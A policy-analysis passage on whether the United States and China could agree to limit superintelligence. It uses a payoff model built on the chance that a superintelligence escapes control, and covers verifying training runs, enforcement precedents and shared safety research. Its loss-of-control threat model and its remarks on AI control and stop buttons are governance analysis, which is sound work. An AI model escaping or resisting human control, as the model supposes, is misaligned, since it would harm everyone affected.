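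Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published his own warning on 13 September. The Korea Times reports that he feared "hostile forces" could use AI to threaten China's political, institutional and ideological security, as well as its critical computer systems. He fears enemies who have full control of their AI, and a limit on superintelligence would reduce that danger only if those enemies complied with it.

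Around the start of September, Chinese state television had set out China's conditions for the talks in a post that outsiders widely took to be an official signal. Washington would have to separate genuine security threats from technological competition and prove that any rules applied equally to American companies. The post also raised the possibility of joint testing, and perhaps regulation, of capabilities that could cause serious harm. The Center for American Progress argues that the United States has mostly met the second condition, since it took Mythos and Fable off the market for weeks and has put no such restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. But the American government keeps its system for reviewing models secret, so Beijing can't easily check whether it applies equally.

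### A game with two states

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the AI companies to players in the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people each do what is best for themselves and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Bessent's reasoning about China has the same structure. Whether it is correct depends partly on how dangerous the technology is, as a small model with invented numbers can show.

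Suppose the United States and China each choose to race for superintelligence or to hold back. If both hold back, each gets 4, from the benefits of ordinary AI and a stable relationship. If one races alone and keeps control of what it builds, it gains 10 and the other loses 6. If both race and keep control, neither gains an advantage and each gets 0. But if either side races, there is a probability *q* that superintelligence escapes control, and then each side loses 20 instead.

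A country that races alone can therefore expect 10(1 − *q*) − 20*q*, or 10 − 30*q*. The country left behind can expect −6(1 − *q*) − 20*q*, or −6 − 14*q*.

| | China holds | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds** | 4 each | US: −6 − 14*q*; China: 10 − 30*q* |
| **United States races** | US: 10 − 30*q*; China: −6 − 14*q* | −20*q* each |

If the rival holds back, holding back is better when 4 exceeds 10 − 30*q*, that is, when *q* is above 0.2. So a country that sees more than a one in five chance of disaster has no incentive to cheat if its rival keeps the agreement. But if the rival races, racing is better at any *q* below 1, because a country that holds back suffers the same disaster if the rival's system escapes and loses the competition if it doesn't.

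That last result assumes that two countries racing are no more dangerous than one. But companies in a close race probably test less, and two systems could escape instead of one. If a two-sided race adds 0.2 to the risk (for values of *q* up to 0.8), each racer gets −20*q* − 4, and holding back alone is the better choice when *q* is above one third.

There are now three situations. Below 0.2, each country races whatever the other does. Between 0.2 and one third, each does what it expects the other to do, so both could hold or both could race. Above one third, each holds back even if the other doesn't. The table below gives the payoffs a country expects from racing and holding for one belief in each range, including the extra risk from a two-sided race:

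| The country's belief about *q* | If the rival holds | If the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Race 7, hold 4 | Race −6, hold −7.4 |
| 0.3 | Race 1, hold 4 | Race −10, hold −10.2 |
| 0.4 | Race −2, hold 4 | Race −12, hold −11.6 |

The two governments needn't agree about *q*. If one believes it is 0.1 and the other 0.3, the more confident country races. The cautious one would hold back if its rival did, but since it can see that the rival won't, it narrowly prefers to race too. By their own estimates, the confident country ends up with −6 and the cautious one with −10, when both could have had 4. If the cautious country had believed *q* was 0.4, it would have held back even while the other raced.

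### Tegmark's claim and Bessent's

Tegmark said that Beijing would have an incentive not to build AGI even if the United States didn't exist. A country with no rival faces roughly the choice in the middle column of the table, where a moderate fear of disaster is enough to make holding back worthwhile. So he could be right about a China without rivals even if its leaders are much less pessimistic than he is.

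Tegmark's argument is much less secure, however, in the right-hand column, where the United States races. Leaders who put *q* at 0.3 would race against a country that was racing but not against one that held back. Tegmark's own estimate of *q* is far above one third, so under the model a government that shared it should stop whatever its rival did. Xi treats loss of control as preventable, which suggests a *q* closer to 0.1 than 0.4, though his remarks may not support any numerical estimate.

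The opposite claim, that rivalry rules out cooperation, also fails in this model. The two countries are rivals throughout, but at 0.3 both can still hold, each for selfish reasons, as long as each expects the other to hold. Bessent's statement is a reasonable response for a country that believes the value is 0.3 and is sure China will race. But if China sees America the same way, each country is racing only because it expects the other to race.

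Even a country whose estimate is 0.1 would rather have both hold than both race, since 4 is better than −6. But it can't be trusted to hold unless cheating is likely enough to be noticed. Suppose that when a country is caught, its rival starts racing too. If *d* is the chance of being caught, the expected payoff from cheating is 7(1 − *d*) − 6*d*, which is less than 4 once *d* exceeds 3/13, or about 23 percent. Inspections that caught one cheat in four would therefore be enough, provided they caught it early. Once the superintelligence is finished, the rival can no longer deter cheating by threatening to race.

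The threat to race in response to cheating also has to be believable, and a badly frightened country has trouble making it so. At 0.4, it prefers to hold back even if the other side races, so the other side can cheat without expecting a race in return. Sabotage might then be a more credible punishment. This is probably the best argument for MAIM, which would in that case support an agreement rather than replace one.

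The model leaves a lot out, and its thresholds depend on numbers I would not defend. If winning alone were worth 40 instead of 10, a country whose rival held would prefer to hold too only if it believed *q* was above 0.6. Someone who expects superintelligence to bring permanent world dominance will think agreement much less likely than someone who thinks good ordinary AI can supply most of the benefits.

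It also assumes that a country considers its own system as dangerous as its rival's. If the Center for American Progress is right, the Party is relaxed about Chinese laboratories and nervous about American ones. Bessent has the opposite worry. Two countries that think this way can both be afraid without agreeing, because each wants a limit on the other.

### What inspectors could check

An agreement to hold back has to define racing, and the definition should rest on something outsiders can detect, most obviously a large training run. China's draft export controls set a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. A run of that size would occupy 29,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 100 days if each ran at 40 percent of its top speed, or about 4 × 10^14 operations a second. With cooling, the chips would draw about 40 megawatts, roughly as much as 30,000 American homes. The computing power expected in Guizhou this year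 could complete such a run in two months.

A large AI data center is hard to hide. Satellites can photograph the buildings, cooling equipment and power lines. Sales records show roughly how many advanced chips a country has imported, and inspectors could visit a declared site and count its chips.

Counting chips doesn't show how they are being used, since the same chips can be used to train a new model or answer customers' questions. Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes a way to find out. Each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model it was working on, and the developer would give inspectors a record of the whole training run. The inspectors would rerun a few short stretches and check that the results matched the snapshots. A developer that had secretly used the chips for something else would have gaps it couldn't explain. *In Which Areas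 of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) cautions that methods like this are at an early stage and would have to withstand physical tampering. It suggests spot checks on chip shipments as a backup.

Chips made inside China are harder to count. Outsiders can estimate how many advanced chips American laboratories use because a few foreign companies make nearly all of them. Huawei's suppliers are in China, however, and the government does not have to publish their output. Smuggled chips are also missing from the records, and each new American restriction gives Chinese companies another reason to keep their purchases secret.

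Any fixed limit on computing power will also become weaker as researchers find more efficient methods. If the computing needed for a given result halved every year, a system that takes 29,000 chips today would take about 3,600 in three years, and a company could spread those over several ordinary data centres. The inspectors would have to keep lowering the limit, and it would eventually cover harmless research.

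Algorithms and trained models leave almost no trace. A better algorithm can be a few pages of text, and a finished model is a file. The weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, at two bytes per parameter, would fit on one large hard drive. An inspector who found an empty data centre couldn't tell whether a copy of the model was running somewhere else.

Inspectors also can't establish that a system is under control. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection by an American institute that wants to stop anyone from building superintelligence, includes an official Chinese statement that humanity must always be able to press the "stop button". Inspectors can confirm that a data centre has an off switch, but not that its operators would see a reason to use it in time if the system were cleverer than they are. So the only limit on superintelligence that anyone could check is probably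 a limit on building it, and even that would depend on measurements of hardware.

### Can a one-party state keep its side?

China's government could enforce a limit on superintelligence on its companies faster than most governments, as the withdrawal of chatbot characters and the Manus case suggest. A Chinese developer ordered to halt a training run could not appeal to an independent court or expect a newspaper to take its side.

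But the government's power to order a company to stop also makes it harder for foreigners to know whether China is complying. It could order the company to continue in secret, or move the project to an army laboratory, which the chatbot rules don't cover. More than 1,200 employees of Western laboratories signed a public warning about their own industry, and outside researchers published reports on OpenAI's agents within weeks of the attack on Hugging Face. By contrast, a Chinese engineer who told foreign inspectors about a secret project would risk prison for espionage.

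The Soviet Union is a useful precedent because it broke an arms treaty that had no inspections but complied with one that did. It joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspections, and then ran a secret germ weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. Western governments suspected this but learned the programme's scale only when a senior scientist defected in 1989. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the Soviet Union let American inspectors live beside one of its missile factories, and it destroyed the missiles the treaty banned on schedule. After those inspections ended in 2001, the United States accused Russia of developing a missile that violated the treaty.

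In the United States, by contrast, outsiders can see much of what AI laboratories do, but the government's promises may not last. A president can abandon an agreement that a predecessor signed, sometimes even if the Senate has ratified it. Companies can sue to block a restriction. The 2025 US export rule on AI models lasted four months, so a Chinese negotiator could reasonably ask how long an American limit on training would last. State laws may be more stable. The Center for American Progress notes that an Illinois law will require independent audits of frontier AI companies from January 2028.

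Authoritarian rule makes an agreement easier to carry out while the leadership wants it and much easier to break once the leadership doesn't, so I don't think it settles the question either way. A treaty with China should therefore rely on inspectors with access to the buildings that hold the chips, rather than on Chinese law, wherever possible. Beijing would probably resist, as it has with nuclear inspections, because a count of its chips would show how far behind it is.

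### Safety work that rivals can share

Rivals can also cooperate by sharing research, without agreeing to limit AI. Bucknall and colleagues ask which kinds of AI safety research the United States and China could do together at acceptable risk to both. They consider four dangers: the work might make AI more powerful everywhere, help the rival catch up, reveal secrets about other technology or infrastructure, or let a hostile partner do damage, for example by hiding a back door in shared software.

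| Area of work | Example | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Confirming how much computing a training run used | Inspectors learn about a site's hardware and security; one side plants a back door |
| Protocols | A common definition of an AI incident | A state writes the standard to suit its own companies |
| Infrastructure | Shared computing power or research software | A partner uses it to build stronger models, or tampers with it |
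| Evaluations | Testing whether a model could help make a biological weapon | The test itself reveals secrets |

They judge the first two areas to be easier than the others, but don't advise abandoning the rest. Verification research is relatively safe because it mostly confirms what a developer has already claimed, and a method for proving how much computing someone used doesn't make a model more capable. To reduce the danger of back doors, they suggest developing the tools in public and paying people who find flaws. Protocols, which include the reporting rules that the incident channel needs, are safer still because they mostly record what both sides already know.

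Much other safety research is harder to separate from progress in AI. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains it to produce more of the kind they prefer. Researchers valued it as a way to make models behave, but it also made the models much more useful. A method for keeping a superintelligence obedient would be an extreme case, because a superintelligence would be worth owning only if it obeyed.

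The United States has shared safety technology with a rival before. In the early 1960s it gave the Soviet Union the basic design of permissive action links, which prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. An accidental Soviet explosion would have been a disaster for Americans too, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing much about the weapons. The Center for American Progress makes a similar case for publishing research on AI control, and thinks it could be worthwhile even if China published nothing in return. Chinese developers might build the methods into open-weight models that people use worldwide.

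Scientists from the two countries already work together more than their governments do. American AI safety researchers have written more papers with Chinese colleagues than with those of any other country since 2017, although most of their work has no foreign co-author. CISS, the Tsinghua University centre that published *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026), has worked with the Brookings Institution since October 2019. Sun Chenghao, a researcher there, told Lianhe Zaobao that the two sides should start with limited risks that neither wants and that both can verify. He accepts that some of Amodei's measures have a legitimate security purpose, but says they become trade policy if they are judged by whether they slow China down.

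In the two-state game, sharing control research can leave both countries worse off. Suppose both believe *q* is 0.3 and are holding back, each trusting the other to do the same. If someone then publishes a method that lowers *q* to 0.1, racing becomes better than holding for both, so they race, and the result each can expect falls from 4 to −6. If they were already racing, the same discovery would raise the expected result from −10 to −6. At present, companies in both countries are building more capable systems as fast as their chips and money allow, so publishing seems right. Verification research avoids this problem because it makes cheating riskier without making a superintelligence any safer to build.
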